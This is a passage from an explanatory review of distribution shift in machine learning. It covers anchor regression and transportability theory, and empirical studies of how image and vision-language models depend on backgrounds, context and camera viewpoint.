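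In the example with the hidden H, γ = 5 gives X a weight of 9/7, which is between the causal weight of 1 and the least-squares weight of 5/3. This is the best weight for shifts in X of up to √5 (about 2.24). The errors below are calculated from the equations, with a fixed shift in X replacing A.

| Shift in X | Least squares (weight 5/3) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 (weight 9/7) | Causal rule (weight 1) |
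|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 2.24 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5 |

Least squares has the lowest error for shifts below about 1.5, anchor regression for shifts between about 1.5 and 3.5, and the causal rule for larger shifts.

Choosing γ means deciding how large a shift to prepare for. Bühlmann suggests either settling this in advance or holding out whole environments and choosing the value with the lowest worst-case error on them. The held-out environments represent only future environments that differ by similar amounts.

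The anchor may also affect Y or H directly. It is then not a valid instrument, and the method no longer recovers the causal coefficient, but the guarantee still holds and can cover shifts in Y or H. The guarantee never covers shifts in directions in which the anchor did not move the data. For example, if two hospitals differ only in their patients' ages, using the hospital as an anchor gives no protection against a new brand of scanner. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) develops a related method, DRIG, for environments whose noise differs in more general ways. As the required robustness increases without limit, its solution approaches the causal coefficients under certain conditions, one of which is that the environments do not act directly on Y.

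### Which relationships carry over?

The causal rule and anchor regression are both designed for a whole class of changes. Someone who knows which equations will differ in the new setting can often do better. *Transportability* is the theory of what carries over from one population to another, given such knowledge.

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) uses the example of a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply in New York, where people are older on average. Suppose the treatment helps 20% of younger patients and 40% of older ones, and 70% of people in Los Angeles are younger, compared with 40% in New York. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the treatment would help 26% of people in Los Angeles and 32% in New York. The New York figure combines the age-specific effects from the trial with New York's age distribution.

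Suppose the records contain language proficiency instead of age, and proficiency differs between the cities. The Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment if the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers merely acquire language skills earlier, but not if proficiency differs because New Yorkers are older. The records don't include age, so the data are compatible with both explanations. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one.

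A *selection diagram* represents the required knowledge as a causal graph with an extra node that points to every variable whose equation may differ between the two populations. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that the variable's equation is the same in both. The relationship between Y and a set of features is the same in both populations if conditioning on those features blocks every path from the extra node to Y. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a causal chain blocks the path. A path on which two arrows meet at a common effect is already blocked, and conditioning on that effect opens it.

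Applied to the chain of X₁, Y and X₂, these rules give the following results.

| Equation that differs | Does Y given X₁ carry over? | Does Y given X₁ and X₂ carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Yes | Yes |
| X₂ | Yes | No |
| Y | No | No |

If only the equation for X₁ differs between populations, there is no reason to drop X₂. The causal rule leaves it out and has an error of 10, while using X₂ as well would reduce the error to 0.91. If the equation for X₂ differs, the arrows from the extra node and from Y meet at X₂, so using X₂ as a feature opens a path between the change of population and Y.

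In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) apply the theory to prediction and give an example in which an effect of the target predicts it better than its causes do. The target and all the features are yes-or-no variables. A rule that uses the causes and an unstable feature is wrong 1% and 4% of the time in the two training environments, but 49% of the time in the test environment. A rule that uses only the causes is wrong 20% of the time in all three environments. A rule that copies a single effect of the target is wrong 3% to 5% of the time in all three.

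This is consistent with the minimax theorem because the example assumes that no environment alters the effect's equation, while the theorem allows for environments that do. When the diagram and the data do not determine a rule's error in the new environment, Jalaldoust and colleagues compute an upper bound by searching for the worst case among all causal models that fit both.

This approach depends on knowing enough to draw the diagram correctly. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that specifying where two populations differ is more demanding than drawing a causal graph for one of them. If someone wrongly leaves out an arrow, a rule can meet the theory's conditions and still fail.

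### When the rule for the label changes

If the equation for Y changes, predictions from its causes are no longer guaranteed to stay accurate. Suppose that in the chain Y becomes minus X₁ plus noise. The causal rule's error rises from 10 to 50, but the two-feature rule's error rises only from 0.91 to 1.24, because X₂ still measures Y as before. If instead only the variance of the noise in Y doubles, the causal rule's error doubles to 20, while the other rule's stays below 1. Including an effect of Y therefore protects predictions against changes in how Y arises, though using only causes is still the protection against changes in the effects themselves.

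An image classifier that predicts an annotator's answer has no feature like X₂, because the annotator answers after the photograph is taken, so the answer can't affect the image. Suppose one clinic labels skin lesions "suspicious" if they are more than 6 millimetres wide, and another uses 4 millimetres. A model that has learned the first clinic's rule perfectly will mislabel every lesion between 4 and 6 millimetres at the second. It uses the right feature, but the same photograph has a different correct label at each clinic. Without labelled examples or other information from the second clinic, no training method can correct this. Arjovsky and colleagues exclude such changes from their theory because arbitrary changes to the equation for Y make prediction impossible.

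### Values that training never contained

A stable relationship is useful only where the training data determine it. If every training value of X₁ lies between 0 and 10, the data alone do not determine the relationship at X₁ = 20, even if the equation for Y never changes. The worked example avoids this problem by assuming a straight line, which a few points determine everywhere. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a flexible model needs some assumption of this kind when interventions push the features beyond their training range, so that the function's values inside the range determine its values outside. Their own method assumes the function continues in a straight line.

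In image data, the causes are not separate columns. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a hidden causal factor and a hidden environmental factor together produce each picture, and that only the causal factor determines the label. It also assumes that values of the causal factor that give different labels never produce the same picture, and that the training environments together contain every value of the causal factor.

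Even then, a model that is optimal in every training environment may fail in a new one. That can't happen if the model's internal representation depends only on the causal factor, or if the training data cover every combination of the two factors. Vuong and colleagues point out that nobody can verify such conditions with only a few training environments.

These assumptions fit a change of background better than a change of viewpoint. A cow seen from directly overhead may have an outline unlike any in the training pictures. The shape of the animal still determines the label, but the predictor can't use that fact unless something in training connects this outline with cows.

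## How much do image recognisers depend on the background?

The cow on the beach shows that scenery can mislead a classifier, but a few pictures cannot show how often this happens or how much it lowers accuracy. To measure this, researchers paste objects onto new backgrounds, hide the object and keep the scenery, or photograph the same kinds of object in new places. The best-known evidence dates from 2018 to 2020 and concerns models that are now old. Developers have since trained much larger models on up to billions of web pictures, and researchers have used newer tests to check whether these models still depend on the background.

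### Putting the same object on a different background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped pictures from ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and fish, and called the result ImageNet-9. They used software to cut the object out of each test picture, then pasted it onto the background of another picture. In one version of the test, the new background came from a picture of the same class, so a fish might appear in the water from another fish picture. In another version, it came from a class chosen at random. Because the objects are the same in both versions, the difference in accuracy, or *background gap*, measures how much a model gains from scenery that fits the class.

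Comparing the two pasted versions matters because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background. The table shows the accuracy of two copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on ImageNet's pictures of the nine broad classes.

| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
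| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background of the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background of a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The copy trained on all of ImageNet was about 20 points less accurate on random backgrounds than on the original pictures. It lost 14 of those points even when the new background fitted the class, and the remaining 6 points are the background gap. The copy trained on the nine classes had a gap of 14.3 points. Across all the models that Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes.

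A smaller gap did not mean higher accuracy on mismatched backgrounds, where the two copies of ResNet-50 differ by less than a percentage point. Their gaps differ mainly because the copy trained on the nine classes was more accurate when the background matched the object.

It is unclear why training on all of ImageNet shrinks the gap. Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations. Training a model to distinguish 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. They also varied the amount of training data from a quarter to four times the size of ImageNet-9. Accuracy rose with more data, but the gap hardly changed.

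They also counted the pictures for which a model seemed to need the background. For about 35% of the test pictures, a model trained on unaltered pictures recognised the original but got it wrong once the object was on a random background. This count does not use the same-class pictures as a comparison, so it may include some failures caused by the pasting.

### Backgrounds without objects, and the most misleading backgrounds

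Xiao and colleagues tested the background alone by covering the object with repeated strips of the surrounding scenery. Models trained on the nine classes still gave the right class for 42% to 46% of these pictures, and models trained on all of ImageNet for 12% to 21%. Random guessing would score 11%. Not all of this success comes from the scenery, because the cover still shows roughly how big the object is. A model trained only on objects against black, with no scenery to learn from, scored about 23%.

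The researchers then searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one that made the model answer with the background's class. The most effective insect background made the model answer "insect" for 52% of the non-insect objects. These figures describe the worst case, in which someone chooses the background to fool the model, so the background gap is a better guide to how much an ordinary mismatch lowers accuracy.

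Xiao and colleagues conclude that more accurate models tend to depend on backgrounds less, but their results are more mixed. Of the five ImageNet models in their main comparison, the least accurate had a background gap of 13.6 points and scored 15.7% on backgrounds alone. The most accurate had a gap of 7.8 points and scored 20.6%. Better models extracted more information from the background but lost less accuracy when it was misleading, presumably because they had also become better at recognising the object, so that a model that associated water with fish could still recognise a bird standing in it.

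*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) describes a test that adds random noise to the part of a picture containing a spurious feature and leaves the object in place. For one background feature of loggerhead turtles, the noise cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 97% to 23% and CLIP's from 85% to 31%, although CLIP had learned from web captions rather than ImageNet labels. These are examples from a single class, and the average effect could be much smaller.

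Dependence on the background varies a lot between classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compares 89 models on pictures with strong and weak spurious cues for each class. The models tended to lose the most accuracy on the same classes when the cues were weak, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs. This suggests that much of the problem comes from the pictures the models have in common rather than the design of any one model.

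### Animals at new camera sites

Pasted pictures isolate the effect of the background but look unnatural. The wildlife-camera pictures of Beery and colleagues show a change of background that occurs in practice. Each camera stays in one place, so its pictures all have nearly the same background, and an automatic trigger takes them, so no photographer chooses the moment or framing. The dataset contains 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten sites. They tested it on pictures taken on odd-numbered days at the same sites and on pictures from nine other sites.

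The error rate more than doubled at the new sites. The new and training sites had a similar mix of species, so a difference in species probably does not explain the increase. Collecting more pictures at the training sites helped little. For pictures cropped to the animal, accuracy at new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. By a rough estimate, the classifier needed 10,000 training examples of a species to do as well at new sites as it did at familiar ones with 500.

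The background probably explains only part of this gap, because about half the gap remained after cropping. The cropped rectangles still contain a little scenery, and sites also differ in other ways. Some cameras use infrared light and others a white flash, and animals pass at different distances and angles. At one new site, the classifier labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon.

Finding an animal transferred better to new sites than identifying it. A detector's score for drawing a box in the right place was about 77 out of 100 at familiar sites and 71 at new ones. When Beery and colleagues used the clearest frame from each burst of pictures, the score was about 85 at both. *WildIng* (2026) combines the dataset with pictures from the African savanna to study shifts between regions.

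### How Waterbirds makes the background misleading

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to control the link between bird and background. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto photographs of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, each class appears equally often on both backgrounds.

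A rule that used only the background would get every mismatched bird wrong but still score 95% on average, because the average weights each group by its share of the training set. Ordinary training does better on both measures, with 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy, so the model did learn something about the birds.

The model's worst-group accuracy on new pictures was 60.0%, even though it classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It seems to have memorised these rare cases without learning a rule that worked for new ones. When the researchers used a strong penalty to prevent the model from fitting the training set perfectly, worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, it fell to 6.7%. Average accuracy was still 95.7% and 93.8%, close to what the background alone would give.

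Waterbirds shows that ordinary training can produce recognisers that rely on the background, but not how strongly recognisers rely on it in everyday photographs. Its designers chose the 95% match between birds and backgrounds and used only four kinds of scenery. Some of its labels are also wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* includes tests on a corrected version. In the same paper, changing the mix of species in the rarest group noticeably lowered the worst-group accuracy of most of the remedies compared. A score on Waterbirds therefore depends partly on which birds are in a small group.

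### Did training on web pictures remove the dependence?

CLIP can classify pictures without training on the task. The user writes a short description of each class, and the model picks the description that best matches the picture. If CLIP does worse on mismatched Waterbirds pictures, its sensitivity to the background must come from its earlier training on web pictures and captions, because it has not trained on the dataset and its artificial 95% link.

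*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports such a drop for a version of CLIP trained on 400 million pictures with captions. The model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a larger problem for a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50, whose accuracy averaged 90.8% but was 44.9% on the worst group. The model version and the wording of the class descriptions could both contribute to the difference.

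Other unusual combinations of object and background cause errors. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP had to choose between "crab" and "spider", and it correctly identified only 42% of the spiders on a beach, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues introduced CounterAnimal, a collection of natural photographs designed to expose CLIP's dependence on backgrounds. It shows the same kinds of animal in common and less common surroundings. All the CLIP models tested in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) were more than 5 points less accurate on the animals in less common surroundings.

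The background cannot be the only cause of that drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* also tests a method that isolates the object before classifying it, and for two of the larger models the gaps stayed at about 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* attributes the drop mainly to differences in viewpoint and in the animal's size in the picture, and to confusion between similar species. In natural photographs, animals in unusual places may also appear at unusual angles or distances. Pasting the same object onto different backgrounds avoids this problem but introduces artefacts.

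### Do larger models and datasets help?

Some evidence suggests that larger models are less easily misled. *From What to How* (2025) tests how well versions of CLIP distinguish real examples of a class from pictures that contain only things associated with it. Larger versions consistently did better. CLIP also did better on these misleading pictures than linear classifiers trained on image features.

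In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) examined the question on a much larger scale, testing 194 publicly available models that match pictures with text. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and were trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion examples.

The researchers used two tests of misleading features. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the model must predict whether a person has blond hair. Few of the blond people are men, so the misleading feature is gender rather than background. In UrbanCars, the model must distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. The test's designers pasted each car onto an urban or rural background and added another object, such as a traffic light or a cow. In some images, the background,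 the added object, or both point to the wrong answer.

Sarridis and colleagues ranked the models by size and by accuracy and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none. Model size had a correlation of 0.68 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA and only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Training-set size had correlations of 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41 with the same three measures.

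Models of different sizes often differ in other ways too, so the researchers also made 26 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model with the same design and training set. The larger model was on average 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. UrbanCars had large changes in both directions, with worst-group accuracy rising in 12 comparisons and falling in 13. In one family of models, it went from 82% to 34% and then to 50% as size increased. This is good evidence that larger models do not reliably do better on this test, but weak evidence that size itself does harm.

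The UrbanCars result also involves features other than the background. When Sarridis and colleagues grouped the pictures by which features conflicted with the type of car, the correlations between size and accuracy changed considerably.

| UrbanCars pictures | Correlation of accuracy with model size | Correlation of accuracy with training set size |
|---|---|---|
| Background and added object both fit | 0.52 | 0.53 |
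| Only the background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Only the added object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models were still usually more accurate when only the background was misleading, so the near-zero correlation for worst-group accuracy does not mean that size generally fails to help with misleading backgrounds. The correlation is about as strong when the background fits, so larger models may simply be better at recognising cars rather than less dependent on the background. A background gap for each model would distinguish these explanations, which correlations with accuracy alone can't do.

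The choice of training pictures also seems to matter. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion examples, averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to curation, but these averages combine models with different designs. In their results, models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, the same as models trained on CommonPool-1B, an unfiltered dataset of matched size from the same source. Filtering was associated with much higher scores on ImageNet and CelebA, though, so its benefit may depend on which misleading feature the test contains.

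Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between these models. Three that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86% on UrbanCars. The wording of the class descriptions also makes some difference. With a larger set of descriptions, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, still well below the 0.49 for training set size.

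### People in the wrong scene

Researchers can also use video to separate an object from its surroundings. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) used clips that show a person from one video against the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. They counted how often a model's prediction matched the person's action and how often it matched the action associated with the background.

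Given a single frame and 400 possible actions, CLIP named the person's action in 4.3% of clips and the action that matched the background in 15.1%. Distinctive settings caused the most errors. When the background came from a weather forecast, CLIP answered "presenting weather forecast" for 89% of the clips. It never answered "playing clarinet" when the background came from a clip of a clarinettist, probably because people play the clarinet in many kinds of places.

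Zhou and colleagues then tested InternVL3, a family of models that answer questions about video. They gave the models five possible answers, which were the person's action, the background's action and three unrelated actions. The version with 8 billion parameters chose the person's action in 40.3% of clips and the background's in 48.8%. With 78 billion parameters, the figures were 45.7% and 48.4%. The larger model recognised more actions, but the background misled it almost as often. Its extra correct answers must have come almost entirely from clips on which the smaller model had chosen an unrelated action.

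When shown more frames, the models named the person's action more often and the action associated with the background less often. Movement probably provides evidence about the action that a still picture lacks. For this task, giving a model better information about the person reduced its dependence on the background more than making the model larger did.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

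Many newer models combine image recognition with a language model, so they can answer open questions instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. SpuriVerse, the collection of 124 misleading cases, tests these models. Yang and colleagues built it from 55,911 questions, of which GPT-4o answered 11,225 incorrectly. GPT-4o and then human annotators selected errors that a misleading feature could explain. The researchers then checked each candidate on generated pictures with and without the feature.

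Background scenery accounts for a minority of the 124 cases. In 37%, the model seems to focus on the most prominent part of the picture, and in another 33%, an object that often accompanies the wrong answer misleads it. The remaining 30% includes errors due to the setting, such as predicting that a person near a lake is wet, along with three other categories. The results are therefore more about misleading associations in general than about backgrounds.

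Larger models were not consistently better on SpuriVerse. The Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion parameters scored 37.9%, while the version with 90 billion scored 31.5%. The larger Qwen2.5 model scored 37.9% and the smaller one 33.9%. With only 124 questions, a difference of a few points is not strong evidence that either size is better.

Further training had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two smaller models on generated pictures of some of the misleading associations, then tested them on associations left out of the training. The table shows the results for the original SpuriVerse pictures and for ordinary questions.

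| Model and extra training | Unseen misleading cases | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, none | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.2, misleading cases | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.2, misleading and ordinary cases | 71.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5, none | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5, misleading cases | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5, misleading and ordinary cases | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn a general skill of avoiding misleading associations. The improvement on unseen cases supports this, but a model could also improve by learning to reject obvious answers, because the most obvious answer to every SpuriVerse question is wrong. This would also explain why both models became worse at ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is often right. Adding ordinary questions to the training reduced this loss but did not eliminate it.

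Telling GPT-4o to identify and disregard misleading features also helped, raising its score on the 124 original pictures from 16% to 42% while lowering its score on ordinary questions by only about 2 points. The model could evidently extract more of the relevant information from the pictures than its usual answers reflected.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (*Vision Language Models Are Biased*, 2025) found a similar problem when they asked models to count. They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They counted correctly only 17% of the time on the altered ones, and 76% of their answers fit the usual version instead. The newer GPT-5 and Grok-4 did similarly badly.

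When the researchers removed the backgrounds, counting accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points, to 38%. The share of answers that matched the familiar fact fell from 76% to 35%. Backgrounds that help a model recognise a familiar subject seem to make it more likely to answer from memory instead of counting.

This dependence differs from the one in Waterbirds because a farmyard makes the model more confident that it is seeing a normal chicken, rather than making it mistake the chicken for something else. "Background" also has a broad meaning here. For photographs, Vo and colleagues cut the subject out of its surroundings, but for flags, game boards and other designs, they sometimes redrew the surroundings to look substantially different. The 21 points are an average over both kinds of change.

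Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' visual components, before the language model uses it. The classifier identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy, which suggests that the visual components are not the main problem. Their output contained the information, but the full models did not use it properly. In two families of open models, the larger versions tended to do worse than the smaller ones. One possible reason is that a larger language model is more strongly biased towards the number of legs a chicken normally has.

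Results from August 2026 show that context can still make small open models report objects that are not there. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* describes tests in which a model must say whether a picture contains an object. The pictures are divided into four groups by whether they contain the object and whether they contain things that usually accompany it. Accuracy on each model's worst group was 46.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 47.5% for the newer Qwen3.5-9B. When pictures contained the usual context but not the object, an unmodified model wrongly reported the object 56% to 65% of the time.

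Random guessing would score about 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so the models did worse than chance on their hardest group. The rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use, because the researchers selected or edited pictures to expose it. The models are also small, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and the strongest public models of late 2026 are far more capable. The figures show that some models released in 2026 still depend on context, but they don't measure how often the strongest models make such errors.

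## What happens when an object is seen from an unfamiliar angle?

A new camera angle changes an object's outline, hides some of its parts and reveals others. Cropping or masking the picture does not help, because the object itself looks unfamiliar. A new background, by contrast, leaves the object's own pixels unchanged, so researchers can cut out a bird and paste it onto another scene.

An unfamiliar angle is also often a diversity shift. The Waterbirds dataset includes a few waterbirds on land, so a training method can give those pictures more weight. But if the training photographs show chairs only from the front and the side, the method has no pictures of chairs from below to weight more heavily.

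### What familiar views leave undetermined

A classifier can recognise a new outline, like that of the cow seen from overhead, only if something connects it with familiar outlines. Without that connection, two classifiers can agree on every familiar view and still give different answers for a view from below.

A tin can seen from the side has a rectangular outline, and from above it has a circular one. Nothing about the rectangles, taken as flat patterns, connects them to the circle. Two further assumptions could make the connection:

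- **Shared three-dimensional structure.** If the familiar pictures all show one solid object, enough side views determine most of its shape, and geometry then gives the view from above. This still leaves out surfaces that no training picture showed, such as the underside of a car.
- **Transfer between categories.** If similar objects change their appearance in similar ways as the camera moves, a model that has seen many cars from the front and the side may recognise the side of a car it has seen only from the front.

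*Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) points out that popular image models such as CLIP are not explicitly built to treat a scene's content as independent of the viewpoint. They have to learn any such regularity from their training pictures.

For some views, neither assumption is enough. A painting and a mirror both look like thin strips when seen exactly edge-on. The image doesn't contain enough information to tell them apart, so even an ideal classifier has to guess.

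### Everyday objects in assigned poses

Large image collections mostly contain photographs that people chose to share, so they tend to show objects from typical angles. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects at home, following instructions that randomly specified one of four rooms, one of three camera angles (from above, at 45 degrees or from the side) and one of 50 rotations of the object. A box on the phone's screen showed the required pose, which people could match to within about 20 degrees. The researchers collected 95,824 pictures from 5,982 people and kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object.

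The instructions assign the room and the angle at random, regardless of the type of object, so they act as an intervention on the nuisance factors. The intervention is imperfect because some objects are hard to balance in certain poses.

Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers published between 2012 and 2018, all trained on ImageNet. On the 113 kinds of object that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. Newer classifiers did better on both, but the gap remained. In a preliminary test, seven people identified the objects about 95% of the time.

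How much of the fall came from the angle is less clear. Barbu and colleagues report gaps between the best and worst conditions of 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for camera angle. They ranked the conditions from best to worst within each class and averaged across classes, which produces a gap even when the condition makes no difference. A class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. If a classifier recognised 29% of them regardless of the room, the best and worst rooms would still differ by about 15 points on average by chance. For the three camera angles, the gap from chance would be about 10 points. Accuracy varied widely between classes, which makes these chance gaps somewhat smaller. The breakdown is still weak evidence of how much each factor contributed, though this problem does not affect the overall fall.

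*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) raises a different objection, that Barbu and colleagues gave the classifiers whole scenes, often containing several objects, rather than pictures cropped to the target object. Clutter may therefore explain some of the errors, although Barbu and colleagues describe the target objects as mostly centred and rarely hidden.

They also tested whether a few examples would solve the problem. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet pictures raised its accuracy from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64. On eleven other datasets, eight pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. The network's existing features apparently did not separate these objects well, though the experiment did not test retraining the whole network.

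Researchers still use ObjectNet, and *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes it among five robustness tests. The 2019 scores are for classifiers of that decade and don't show how well current models perform.

### Turning one object at a time

With computer graphics, researchers can change an object's pose and keep everything else the same. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, on a plain background. Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, recognised 83% of the renderings in ordinary poses, compared with 77% of real ImageNet photographs, so the renderings were realistic enough for the classifier. At random positions and rotations, it recognised the median object in only 3.09% of poses.

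That figure overstates the effect of rotation, because the random poses also varied the distance. Most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues separated these factors in a second experiment. For each object, they took 100 poses that the classifier got right, then changed one setting at a time to random values.

| Setting changed | Typical share of changes that caused an error | Typical smallest change that caused an error |
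|---|---|---|
| Turning left or right (yaw) | 69% | 10.3° |
| Tipping forwards or backwards (pitch) | 83% | 8.0° |
| Tilting sideways (roll) | 81% | 9.2° |
| Moving horizontally | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Moving vertically | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Moving nearer or farther | 81% | 5.4% change in size |

Turning a vehicle left or right reduced the classifier's accuracy less than tipping it over. This fits the idea that the classifier does worse on views that are rare in its training pictures, since photographs show vehicles from many sides but seldom upside down. The classifier was also far more accurate on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every angle. The small changes in the last column are harder to interpret, because the starting poses were random and the classifier may have barely recognised many of them.

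Alcorn and colleagues also report that 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence fooled AlexNet, an older classifier. But AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so the overlap mainly shows that both models failed on nearly every pose, rather than that they share the same blind spots.

*Objaverse* (2022) describes a larger test of this type, which showed each object in twelve random orientations. Models recognised far more objects in at least one of the twelve pictures than in a single random one, partly because they had more attempts. A model that was right on a random 10% of pictures would recognise 72% of objects at least once in twelve attempts.

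Other researchers have searched for misleading views of real objects. Their software builds a three-dimensional representation of an object from photographs and renders it from new positions. It then looks for a range of camera positions that mislead a classifier, because nobody can place a real camera at one exact point. In 2022, a test of 40 classifiers on such views found that their accuracy dropped significantly. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* that training on views from a similar search makes classifiers more robust. These searches measure the worst case, so they show that misleading angles exist for familiar objects, but not how often a user would photograph an object from one.

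### Combining a known object with a known angle

Alcorn and colleagues found that what a network learned about new poses of one object did not transfer easily to other objects in the same class. After they trained AlexNet on unusual poses of their 30 objects, its error on further poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it was still wrong 89.2% of the time. Training on one fire engine seen from below, for example, apparently taught the network little about other fire engines. With only one object per class in training, it had little opportunity to learn more.

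In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) studied when transfer does happen. They asked whether a network that has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side can recognise a Thunderbird from the side. Their main dataset contains realistic renderings of five car models from five ranges of angle, giving 25 combinations. They kept five combinations for testing, in which each car and each angle appeared exactly once. They trained networks on varying numbers of the remaining combinations, always with the same total number of pictures.

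Networks trained on more combinations of object and viewpoint, with fewer pictures of each so that the total stayed the same, did substantially better on combinations left out of training. They did somewhat worse on new pictures of the combinations they had trained on. The same pattern appeared with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and with handwritten digits in different positions and sizes.

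Adding combinations of car and angle could have improved the network's predictions in two ways, which the experiment does not separate. First, it weakens the link between angle and car. When a network sees few combinations, the angle itself helps to predict the car. In the example, a network could answer "Thunderbird" for every front view and "Lancer" for every side view, using the angle much as a cow classifier uses grass. By the measures of Ye and colleagues, with the angle as the feature, the correlation shift in this experiment is 1 and the diversity shift is 0, because every angle occurs in both training and testing but with different cars. Second, adding combinations gives the network more views of each car and more evidence of how a car's appearance changes as the camera moves.

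Two of the additional tests make it less likely that the networks were merely copying from neighbouring views. In one, the researchers started with the training views closest to the held-out angles and added increasingly distant ones, and accuracy on the held-out combinations still rose. In the other, they tested the networks on angles between the side and the back of the car, which no training picture had shown. Networks trained on more combinations did better here too.

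The networks had to name both the car and the angle. Using a separate network for each task worked much better on unseen combinations than sharing one network, even when the separate networks were much smaller. Madan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the networks' individual units. They gave each unit that responded mainly to the type of car two scores:

- *Selectivity* is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the unit's average activity for its preferred car and b is its average for the other cars.
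- *Invariance* is 1 minus the difference between the unit's highest and lowest activity for its preferred car across all angles.

A unit's specialisation score is the square root of its selectivity multiplied by its invariance. If a unit's activity averages 0.8 for the Thunderbird and 0.2 for other cars, and ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 for the Thunderbird, its selectivity is 0.6, its invariance is 0.8 and its specialisation score is about 0.69. Specialisation rose along with accuracy on unseen combinations, and it was higher in the separate networks. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not alter the units to test whether specialisation causes the better accuracy.

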